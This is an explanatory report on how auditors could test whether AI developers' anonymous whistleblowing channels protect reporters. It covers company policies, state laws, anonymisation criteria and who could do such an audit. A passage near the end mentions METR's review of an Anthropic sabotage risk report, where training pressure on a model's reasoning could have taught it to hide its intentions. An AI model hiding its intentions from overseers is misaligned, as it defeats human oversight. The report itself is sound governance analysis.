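# How auditors can test whether an AI developer's anonymous reporting channel is anonymous

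## What do AI developers promise about anonymous reporting?

An anonymous reporting channel lets people who work for an organisation raise a concern about it without giving their name. Companies in many industries run one, mostly to catch fraud, harassment and other misconduct. AI developers also offer theirs so that staff can report a model they think is dangerous, or a breach of the company's own safety rules, without being identified.

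Much of the pressure for anonymous reporting channels came from inside the companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites that demand in *AI Companies*, its open call to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

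The demand for anonymous reporting comes from fear of reprisal. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI points out that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases on record at the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported inside their company. The figure is weaker evidence against internal channels than it looks, because most whistleblowers report internally first, whether or not they face retaliation. Three quarters of the people who won an award from the Commission's whistleblower programme in 2021 had also started internally.

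In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. The company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which all three dispute. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, presents the dismissals as a company policing its safety staff instead of its own behaviour. Koch leads AIWI, so the article is advocacy, and its account of the dispute doesn't mention an anonymous report. The episode helps explain why a researcher might want anonymity, but it doesn't show whether any reporting channel provides it.

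### How a report travels

A person submitting a concern (the reporter) usually starts at a web form or telephone line run by an outside vendor. Anthropic uses the vendor NAVEX, according to AIWI, and OpenAI's Integrity Line also has a web address outside the company's domain. The vendor's platform stores the report and lets the reporter log back in, typically with a case number and password, so that the two sides can exchange messages without an e-mail address. At the developer, an employee called the case manager receives the report on the platform and passes it to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and sends any questions back through the platform. Officers and directors are the last to be informed, often through a periodic summary. The term "reporting channel" covers this whole route, including follow-up messages, and the reporter's name can leak at any point.

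A single report can reach many people. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, the Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and routes each report. Allegations of misconduct go to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, which often works with HR and shares its findings with the appropriate manager. Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision in question, or it may escalate the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation. Anthropic's route, as AIWI described it in December 2025, is shorter. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer go to the company's president.

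Companies often mention anonymity and confidentiality together, but an auditor has to test them differently. Suppose a researcher tells a compliance manager in person that a team skipped a safety test, and the manager agrees not to reveal who reported it. That report is confidential. If the researcher instead submits the same account from home through the vendor's form and leaves the name field empty, the report is anonymous only if the people who receive it do not know who wrote it and cannot find out by the means that the audit considers. An empty name field does not ensure this. An anonymous report can also become confidential later. OpenAI tells anonymous reporters that it may ask to meet them, and although they are free to refuse, a reporter who accepts is no longer anonymous.

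### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their staff

Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's public rules for managing the risks of its models. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the company gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it on its website on 24 March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company says it "cannot unmask" people who report anonymously, but it gives that guarantee only for the hotline tool. The guarantee doesn't cover reports sent by e-mail, because an e-mail carries its sender's address.

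Anthropic also promises to test the hotline periodically and to verify compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its whistleblowing system, but noted that it had no details of what Anthropic measures or how. Those details matter because a hotline test may check only whether a message arrives, and not whether the sender stayed anonymous.

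The policy also covers a narrow subject. When AIWI read it, Anthropic handled other legal violations and misconduct under policies that it had not made public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggestions, and a channel for reporting RSP violations. It describes only the last as anonymous.

OpenAI's promise about its Integrity Line is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI tells people who report anonymously through the line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata is data about a report other than its text, such as the time of sending, the sending device or the properties of an attached file. The promise doesn't cover what data the vendor holds or what the text of the report gives away. In the part of the policy on safety concerns, OpenAI says it will "respect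 your request for anonymity", which is a promise about conduct and much closer to confidentiality. An auditor can test a claim about capability, such as "no way to access", by trying to identify someone, but to check a promise about conduct, the auditor needs evidence of what people at the company did over months.

The exceptions are in a country appendix to OpenAI's document. In Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, but it promises to keep that identity confidential. In the United Arab Emirates, it may have to disclose a reporter's identity to government authorities in an official investigation. Neither clause exempts anonymous reports. The Emirati clause could do little harm to a reporter whom OpenAI has no way to identify. The Korean clause is a greater threat to anonymity because it lets the company ask who the reporter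 is. The appendix gives staff in the European Union more protection than the main text does. OpenAI promises them that it will not share a reporter's identity, or information from which others could deduce it, with anyone beyond authorised personnel without explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure.

That consent rule appears nowhere else in the policy, as AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) observes, so staff in other countries cannot tell whether it protects them. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 policy and judged that the new 13-page version met eight of them wholly or in part. It rated this version the most comprehensive policy that any frontier developer had published. Its remaining complaints, which bear directly on an audit, are that OpenAI gives no information about monitoring of the system or about performance indicators,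 and does not make clear how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and executives. AIWI assessed only the document and acknowledges that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down.

AIWI reported in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and xAI had answered questions about theirs in a November 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Google DeepMind replied that its policy allows anonymous reporting with specific technical measures to protect identity, and pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. xAI answered that anonymous reporting is possible but that its policy specifies no technical measures. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose the strongest option, technical protections plus confidentiality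 for people who give their names. All of these answers are self-reported. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

Staff may not know or believe what their employers promise. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many neither know nor understand their company's system, and some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee could attract attention just by taking the training. AIWI gives no figures for how common these views are, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are not a random sample.

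### What the law requires

Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, reproduced on FindLaw, requires "large frontier developers" to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee may "anonymously disclose" information. SB 53, the state's AI transparency act of September 2025, added the rule, which applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The employee must believe in good faith that the information points to a breach of the act's transparency rules, or to a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and the steps it has taken.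 At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

To provide the monthly updates, the developer needs a way to write back to a person it cannot name, so a one-way form would not satisfy the law, however well it hid the sender. OpenAI's policy commits the company to an update within 30 days in misconduct cases, but for safety concerns it mentions only following up and telling the person that the review has ended. AIWI lists the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to officers and directors among the Californian duties that OpenAI does not expressly take on.

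This section of SB 53 does not define "anonymously". A company could read the word as a duty not to ask for a name, while a nervous employee will take it to mean that the company cannot find out who made the report. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, sees little in the statute to support the employee's reading. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies are "not explicitly barred from seeking out the identity of internal whistleblowers" and will probably be able to work it out, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Read narrowly, that definition covers a single team, which would make a reporter easier to identify. OpenAI avoids this problem because its policy applies to all personnel, including contractors. The section does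 not define "reasonable" either. LawAI gives the example of a channel run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the reporter.

LawAI also found that employees need only good faith to use the channel but must meet a stricter standard to be protected from retaliation afterwards. A researcher who hears from a colleague that a team falsified a safety evaluation, and believes it, can submit a report without having seen any documents. If the company then identifies the researcher and retaliates, section 1107.1(a) protects only an employee who had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information showed a danger or a violation, and a court might find hearsay insufficient. In that case the researcher would have no retaliation claim under that section, despite having used the channel as the legislature intended. The state's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, also requires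 reasonable cause. OpenAI's own ban on retaliation may not help, because the company defines good faith as "a reasonable belief" and, as AIWI notes, has not established that the commitment is legally enforceable beyond what statute already provides. The researcher would therefore have to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

Illinois has followed California. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal process with monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation themselves. An Illinois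 employee whose name comes out will therefore have less legal recourse than a Californian one.

New York's legislature removed a section protecting employees from the final text of the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Workers can still complain anonymously to the state through an official whistleblower portal, which the attorney general urged staff at AI companies to use in September 2026, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. The portal bypasses the employer and imposes no requirements on the developer's own channel. At the federal level, Sayidali and colleagues found only bills and drafts as of August 2026. In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies to keep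 a reporter's identity confidential but lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to have its anonymous channel audited. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois requires one every year, with the first due in 2028, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says the auditor judges whether the company complies with its published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The audit would cover a reporting channel if the framework mentions it or if the auditor counts it among the internal controls, but it is too early to know whether auditors will. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September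 2026 includes a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but President Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Anthropic's undertaking to have outsiders review compliance with its policy is currently the closest written commitment to an audit of a channel.

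## What would a channel have to show to count as anonymous?

An auditor judges a claim against criteria, which state in advance what counts as a pass. The International Organization for Standardization's guideline *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) includes criteria in its definition of an audit. Anthropic says it "cannot unmask" anonymous reporters, and OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata". Neither assurance is a criterion yet, because an auditor could not tell from either one whose abilities to examine, which records to open, or how close to a reporter's name someone would have to get before the company had broken its promise.

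### Splitting the promise into statements

An auditor can break both promises down into four statements:

1. The channel collects no identifier, meaning any data that points to a person or device, such as a name, IP address, login or document author field.
2. The channel keeps no identifier beyond a stated time.
3. Nobody in a stated list of roles can read an identifier.
4. Nobody in those roles can reconstruct an identifier by combining records.

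Each statement needs different evidence. To check collection, the auditor submits a report and captures everything the browser sends. The auditor has to specify whether "collect" means receiving an identifier or writing it to storage, because a web server must receive a network address before it can send a page back, and nearly every web form would fail if receiving counted. To check retention, the auditor searches logs and backups some weeks later. For access, the auditor compares the list of roles with the permissions the system actually grants. Reconstruction is the hardest to check because no single record contains the answer, so someone has to attempt it.

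For Anthropic's "cannot unmask" to be true, its staff must be unable either to read an identifier or to reconstruct one. The claim would still be true if the vendor stored IP addresses, as long as nobody at Anthropic could get them. OpenAI's wording clearly covers reading an identifier, but it is unclear whether it also covers reconstructing one. OpenAI's published policy contains a link to "go/integrity", a format that companies typically use for short links on their internal networks. If a company server handles that link, it may record who opened it and when. OpenAI could then easily match that person to a report that arrived ten minutes later, even without access to the vendor's metadata.

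### What "cannot" commits a company to

A company that says it does not identify reporters is describing its conduct, and a single instance would prove it wrong. A company that says its staff are not permitted to identify reporters is describing a rule, which stays in force even when someone breaks it. A company that says it cannot identify reporters is making a claim about ability. That claim is false if even one person has a workable way to learn a reporter's name, whether or not anyone has used it, so a clean record is not enough to confirm it.

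The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also gives more weight to barriers than to rules. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, cover personal data in general rather than reporting channels, but they address the same problem of whether someone can work out who a record is about. The board tells companies not to treat a contractual ban like a legal one, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. Companies should use such terms only alongside technical measures. The board also warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, which is hard to demonstrate and may change. It gives legal bans more weight because it assumes that people generally obey the law, though evidence of weak enforcement or earlier breaches can rebut that assumption. SB 53 contains no express ban of this kind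 for a Californian developer to cite.

No auditor could confirm a literal "cannot", though, because it rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. The EDPB considers only the "means reasonably likely to be used", given their cost, the time they take, the available technology and the extra information within reach, and it accepts data as anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a very similar standard. The risk has to be "sufficiently remote", and companies may disregard purely hypothetical routes. An auditor can therefore test "cannot" against a written list of means, as long as the list appears next to the conclusion.

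That list has to include help from other people. The EDPB gives the example of a business that lacks the skill to re-identify some data but could easily hire a specialist, and counts the specialist's technique among the business's own means. It also counts a legal right to obtain extra information. By that reasoning, if a developer's contract entitles it to the vendor's server logs, an auditor should assume that the developer can read them, even if it has never asked for them.

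### The people who might find out

A report can be anonymous to one person and not to another. The EDPB therefore assesses anonymity separately for each party that might obtain the data, and it lists rogue employees and colleagues of the person the data describes among the possible parties. At an AI developer, an auditor should consider at least six observers. What each can see will vary between companies, but the table gives a reasonable starting assumption.

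| Observer | What they see of the report | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The text, attachments and follow-up messages | Interviews and internal documents |
| Case manager | Everything the platform shows the developer, including times | Memory of earlier cases and of who has asked for advice |
| IT and security staff | Usually nothing | Logs of networks, devices, doors and document access |
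| Vendor staff | The stored report and the platform's own logs | Little, since they don't know the developer's staff |
| Executive who can instruct several of the others | A summary, or the full report on request | Anything that those people hold |
| Colleague with only local knowledge | Perhaps just an investigator's questions | Who objected in which meeting, and how people write |

The auditor can check once whether a system collects or keeps an identifier, but must check separately whether each of the six parties can read or reconstruct one. The vendor may know when a report arrived, and the security team may know who was online at that moment. Even if neither could trace the reporter alone, an executive who can instruct both could combine the information. At OpenAI, where Security may lead an investigation, people with access to device and network logs could also receive the report.

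A colleague with no access to any system may still recognise the reporter. The ICO describes an employee who reads an absence statistic and realises that it refers to a workmate on long-term sick leave. A developer can't dismiss this risk as a research institute does in one of the EDPB's examples. The institute rules out identification by people who know its patients personally, because a leaked table is extremely unlikely to reach them, but a developer's investigators may interview the reporter's colleagues about the events in the report.

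The EDPB's "simplified approach" would suit an audit with limited time. The assessor ignores the differences between observers and assumes that anyone can use any record or technique that exists. Data that passes can count as anonymous for everybody. If the data fails, the assessor can consider each observer separately, but may miss something that one of them can do. In a reporting channel, the executive comes closest to having all these capabilities, so an auditor could sensibly start there.

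### Measuring how well hidden a reporter is

The anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent a given report, as far as a particular observer can tell. Its size is the simplest measure of anonymity, but it treats everyone in the group as equally likely to have sent the report. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (Serjantov and Danezis, 2002) proposed a measure that accounts for each person's probability of being the sender. The paper studied systems that hide who sent an electronic message, and the same mathematics applies directly to reports.

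Their measure is entropy, which expresses the observer's uncertainty in bits. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that person i sent the report, the entropy is H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective size, the number of equally likely people who would leave the observer just as uncertain. The chance that the observer's best single guess is right is the largest p<sub>i</sub>.

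Suppose 40 people could have written a report about a skipped safety test. The investigator learns that one of them had objected to skipping it and gives that person a probability of 0.5. The other 39 share the remaining 0.5, or about 0.013 each. The main suspect contributes 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 0.5 bits to the entropy, and the others together contribute 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 78 ≈ 3.14 bits.

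| Measure | All 40 equally likely | One person at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity set size | 40 | 40 |
| Entropy | 5.32 bits | 3.64 bits |
| Effective size | 40 | About 12.5 |
| Chance that the best guess is right | 2.5% | 50% |

The investigator's discovery does not change the set size. It does lower the effective size, but an auditor who reported "an effective anonymity set of 12.5" would lead readers to think that a guess succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, when it succeeds half the time.

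A larger workforce makes the discrepancy worse. In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, Tóth, Hornák and Vajda kept one person's probability of being the sender at 50 per cent and added increasing numbers of unlikely candidates. With 101 people, the entropy equals that of 20 equally likely senders, and with 2,501 people it equals that of 100. Entropy can rise without limit this way while the same person remains exposed. Dividing it by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1 does not solve the problem. In their group of 101, having one suspect at 50 per cent gives the same score as having ten suspects at roughly 8.7 per cent each.

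They instead proposed capping the probability that an observer can assign to any possible sender of any message. The cap also guarantees a minimum effective size. If nobody's probability exceeds 5 per cent, the effective size is at least 20. But an effective size of 20 can still leave one person with a probability well above 5 per cent.

For an audit of a reporting channel, the best-guess probability is the right measure. Entropy measures how much more information an observer would need to be certain, but a manager who wants to punish a reporter does not need certainty. Wrong guesses also do harm. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a framework for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, counts people wrongly suspected of whistleblowing among those at risk of reprisal. In the example of the 40, the investigator's best guess is right half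 the time and points at an innocent colleague the other half. The best-guess probability is also practical to estimate, because an auditor can ask a team to guess who sent a series of test reports and count the correct answers.

The cap should apply to each report, because an average can hide one badly exposed reporter among many safe ones. The EDPB similarly regards a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. It is harder to decide how low the cap should be. Tóth and colleagues leave that to the users of a system, but the cap cannot be lower than 1/N when N people could have sent the report, because at least one of them must have a probability of 1/N or more of being the sender. If a developer opens its channel only to a safety team of six, the best guess will be right at least 17 per cent of the time, however good the technology. The developer could lower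 that figure only by letting more people use the channel.

Some of the probability that a particular person wrote the report will usually have nothing to do with the channel. The person who objected in the meeting would be a suspect even if the report had arrived on an unsigned sheet of paper. To separate the two effects, an auditor could have one team guess from the text alone and another from the text plus the channel's records. If the first team gives the likeliest person 30 per cent and the second gives the same person 80, the records account for the increase. The EDPB uses a related comparison for datasets, in which the assessor removes one person's data and checks whether a deduction about that person can still be made. Both figures matter because the promise to staff covers being found out by any route, but only the difference between them shows how much the developer could gain by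 changing its systems.

### Singling out, linking and inference

A cap gives the auditor a pass mark. To find how an observer might reach that cap, the auditor can use three tests that European regulators have applied to anonymised data since 2014. The EDPB's draft guidelines update them as No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Regulators previously called record isolation "singling out", as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* explains, and the ICO still does.

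A record fails the isolation test if it contains a combination of attributes that belongs to only one person. A written report nearly always fails, because no two people would write the same one and because each report has a unique case number that lets the reporter log back in. A record that fails may still be anonymous, so the EDPB calls for further analysis. The ICO notes that telling one record from another does not by itself make a person identifiable.

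For both regulators, though, a company can identify someone without knowing their name if it can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. On a literal reading, an anonymous reporter with a case number might already count as identified. An auditor of a reporting channel needs a narrower definition, under which a reporter is identified only if someone can trace the case number to a particular employee.

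Linking joins a record to another one about the same person. The ICO gives the example of Netflix, which in 2006 published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers with the names removed. Researchers compared them with ratings on the Internet Movie Database and identified the records of known users. A developer's document logs could be used in the same way. If a report quotes an evaluation that only nine people have opened, the log reduces the anonymity set to nine. The EDPB considers linking unlikely where nobody has recorded the information anywhere else. For each item the platform stores, from the time of arrival to an attachment's file name, the auditor should therefore ask where else in the company a matching record exists.

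Inference means deducing something about a person from data that doesn't state it, and it works even on totals. In an example from the EDPB, a company reveals that its six engineers earn a total of €550,000, and an internal report shows that the five in one team earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. The same subtraction works on case statistics. If a quarterly summary mentions four reports, and a second document shows that exactly three of them came from outside a two-person office, one of those two people sent the fourth.

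### The motivated intruder

The ICO applies these ideas through the motivated intruder test, which the UK's information rights tribunal also uses. The assessor imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data and judges whether that intruder would succeed. The assessor assumes the intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and uses investigative techniques such as questioning people who may know more. An organisation can run the test itself, hire outsiders with experience of intruder testing or ethical hacking, or do both. The ICO's guidance has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025, so its details may change.

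The test needs a stronger intruder when it is applied to a reporting channel. The ICO's basic model is an outsider with public sources, but the people a reporter fears may have staff directories and access logs, and investigators routinely question people who know more. The guidance allows for this, because the intruder may be someone with permission to see the data, and the ICO expects assessors to assume greater capabilities where the data is valuable.

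Two of the ICO's assumptions would be too generous for an audit. The ICO treats professionals with duties of confidentiality, such as doctors, as unlikely intruders unless they have some reason to break the rules. An auditor shouldn't extend that trust to a developer's lawyers or compliance staff, whose duty is to the company. The ICO also holds that an educated guess is not identification, even when correct, because the observer must have "a degree of certainty". That is a sensible limit on what counts as personal data, but an employee who is 50 per cent likely to be the reporter could lose their job over an educated guess. Under the EDPB's formulation, which suits an audit better, a technique succeeds if it gives someone enough confidence, in the circumstances, to distinguish a person and treat them differently.

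A channel that passes one audit can also fail a later one. The ICO describes a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years and refused to in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and the press had published more about it. All three changes could happen to an AI developer's safety team within a month. The EDPB also says that AI agents will probably further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, so a search through logs that seemed like too much work at one audit may be routine at the next.

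### Can existing whistleblowing standards serve as criteria?

ISO 37002, a standard written specifically for whistleblowing, does not give auditors ready-made criteria for anonymity. ISO confirmed it as current on 30 July 2026. It covers the whole life of a report, with clauses on confidentiality, data protection and internal audit, and it classes disclosing a whistleblower's identity as a form of harm. It describes anonymous whistleblowing as a case "where information is received without the whistleblower disclosing their identity". Under that definition, any web form with an optional name field offers anonymous reporting, even if the recipient can look up who sent the report. The definition of confidential whistleblowing is stricter because it extends to "any information that can identify" the person. ISO also publishes the document as guidelines for organisations of every kind, so an auditor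 would have to turn its advice into pass-or-fail requirements before using it as a test.

Transparency International's definition is looser still. For Nowers and Terracol, an anonymous report comes from someone who "withholds or attempts to withhold their identity", so a report remains anonymous even if the attempt fails. That suits their purpose of helping organisations count and categorise reports. Their framework is more useful on consequences, because it treats a breach of confidentiality as harm to the whistleblower and has organisations track complaints about such harm. A low number of complaints would still be weak evidence of anonymity, because reporters may never find out that the company has identified them.

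One of Nowers and Terracol's recommendations could make reporters easier to trace. They want organisations to break down anonymised data on reports by gender and, where possible, by ethnicity, disability, job grade, location and other characteristics, to reveal whether some groups fare worse than others. They also stress that organisations must protect identities when they collect and publish this data. A company of 50,000 may be able to do both, but in a safety team of 15, job grade and location alone could point to one person. A form that asks that team for both details is collecting something close to an identifier.

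Neither document is precise enough to serve as criteria for anonymity, so an auditor would have to write their own. They could borrow the observers from the EDPB and the cap from Tóth and colleagues. One criterion might read: "When an employee submits a report through the web form from a personal device, no investigator, case manager, security employee or executive can name the sender with more than a 10 per cent chance of being right, using any record they can open or obtain on request." The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and similar criteria would have to cover vendor staff, colleagues, the telephone line and reports sent from a work laptop. The developer and the auditor should agree on the figure before testing begins, because a developer that has already seen the results could choose a limit it knows it will pass.

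## Who can do the audit without exposing reporters?

To check whether anyone can trace a report, an auditor needs some of the records that a tracer would use, and so might identify the reporter too. A developer therefore needs an auditor who is independent enough to report a bad result and who learns as little as possible about real reporters.

### Five candidates

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. They rated each on AI expertise, risk management, experience of compliance reviews, reputation and handling of sensitive information. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not on trials. The table below covers three kinds of firm, adapting their comparison to a reporting channel, and adds internal auditors and regulators.

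| Candidate | Access it can get | Whom it answers to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Company systems, logs and staff all year round, and vendor records if the contract allows | The board, although its members are company employees | Distance from the people it checks |
| Accounting firm | Whatever the contract grants, usually documents, interviews and walkthroughs | Whoever hired it, within professional standards | Knowledge of AI research, so it may miss clues in a report's text |
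| Security testing firm | Networks, devices and logs, within agreed limits | The client, which may be the security team whose access it is testing | Experience of judging how a company governs itself |
| Specialist AI auditor | Documents, interviews and sometimes unredacted internal reports | The client, often one of very few | Secure handling of files, or experience of compliance reviews |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Government and the courts | Technical staff and speed |

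An auditor's ignorance of frontier AI is a serious weakness in a review of a whole safety framework, but it matters less for a reporting channel, where most of the work is following data through web forms and logs. Handling information securely matters more. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist AI audit firms low on security because their usual clients need less of it than banks or defence contractors do. They rate firms that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research, higher on security and highest on AI expertise, but these firms had never done a compliance review.

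A combination of auditors would probably work best. A security firm could try to trace the test reports, an accounting firm could examine the safeguards and sign the opinion, and an outside AI researcher could read the test reports for clues that only a specialist would notice. Splitting the work also protects reporters, because the tracing team never needs to see a real case and the accountants never need the device logs. Homewood and colleagues warn that joint reviews can blur accountability, which is a good reason to have one firm sign.

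Regulators can compel a company to hand over records, but they have their own reason to want reporters' names, since a reporter is a potential witness. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also caution against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. They propose private auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation.

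Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they are judging usually pays them. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small audit firm may depend on one client for much of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, which would stop a developer from choosing an easy definition of "anonymous".

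Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets conflict-of-interest rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have a family member, partner or housemate there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the choice of reviewer. An auditor of the reporting channel should meet the same rules and report to the board instead of to the staff who run the channel. One director may still need to stand aside, because at least one board member receives any report about the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer.

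### Why internal auditors have to choose a role

Internal auditors are an obvious choice for routine checks because they know the company's systems and can return every month. But many also help run whistleblowing systems by sorting or investigating reports. *Internal audit and whistleblowing*, from the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's UK body, says boards need assurance that the procedures work, and that internal audit "cannot give that assurance if it is directly involved" in managing them or carrying them out. A board whose internal auditors help run the channel therefore needs a separate, independent source of assurance.

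The same position paper weakens that separation, though. The IIA wants internal auditors who have no role in running the channel to have the right to hear about every whistleblowing report, so that they can update their view of the company's risks, and to investigate incidents raised in the reports. Those rights make sense for an audit of fraud controls, but in an audit of anonymity they would add a whole department to the people who might recognise a reporter. An internal auditor who had investigated a case would also be judging their own discretion. A developer could give its internal auditors the subject and outcome of each case and withhold the reporter's text.

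### What outsiders have already examined

The nearest precedent at an AI developer is a single question about whistleblowing that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic. AIWI says that Anthropic informally gave METR information about the use of its whistleblowing system. The exchange appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about the risk report or anything it depended on, such as the published safety documentation for Opus 4. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

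The answer, as METR summarises it, is narrower than the question. It would not cover an employee's complaint that the Opus 4 documentation misstated a biological weapons test, although the question would. METR published no figures on the channel's use and does not describe any check of the answer. The exchange also did not address whether a reporter could stay anonymous.

Another part of the review shows why an auditor should press for evidence. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions, so they could spot mistakes. An auditor of a reporting channel could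 likewise ask the developer to let employees check its statements about who can open reports.

METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 also commits the company to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy commits Anthropic to maintaining a process for anonymous reports, so the reviewer could examine the channel, but the policy does not require this. Because the review covers procedure and not outcomes, the reviewer might confirm that the channel exists without trying to trace anybody. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, last updated on 26 May 2026, contains no mention of a published review of this kind.

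Proposals for wider audits would give outsiders much more access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have governance records, staff interviews and other non-public information, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. At the second, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. An audit of a reporting channel needs at least the second level, because it tests what the company itself can find out. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an auditor could not rule out that a developer had failed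 to disclose a log.

### How an audit can unmask someone

The most obvious danger is that an auditor who reads real case files will identify a reporter. After reading a detailed account of a skipped safety test, the auditor may recognise the writer in an interview, or repeat a telling detail to a manager. Test reports avoid this danger because their senders are volunteers, and auditors can use them to answer most questions about what data the channel reveals. But test reports don't show how investigators treated genuine reporters, so an auditor will need to see some real files to check a promise such as OpenAI's to "respect your request for anonymity". The auditor could read a sample at the vendor's office, on the vendor's equipment, after the vendor has masked names, job titles and teams, and take no copies.

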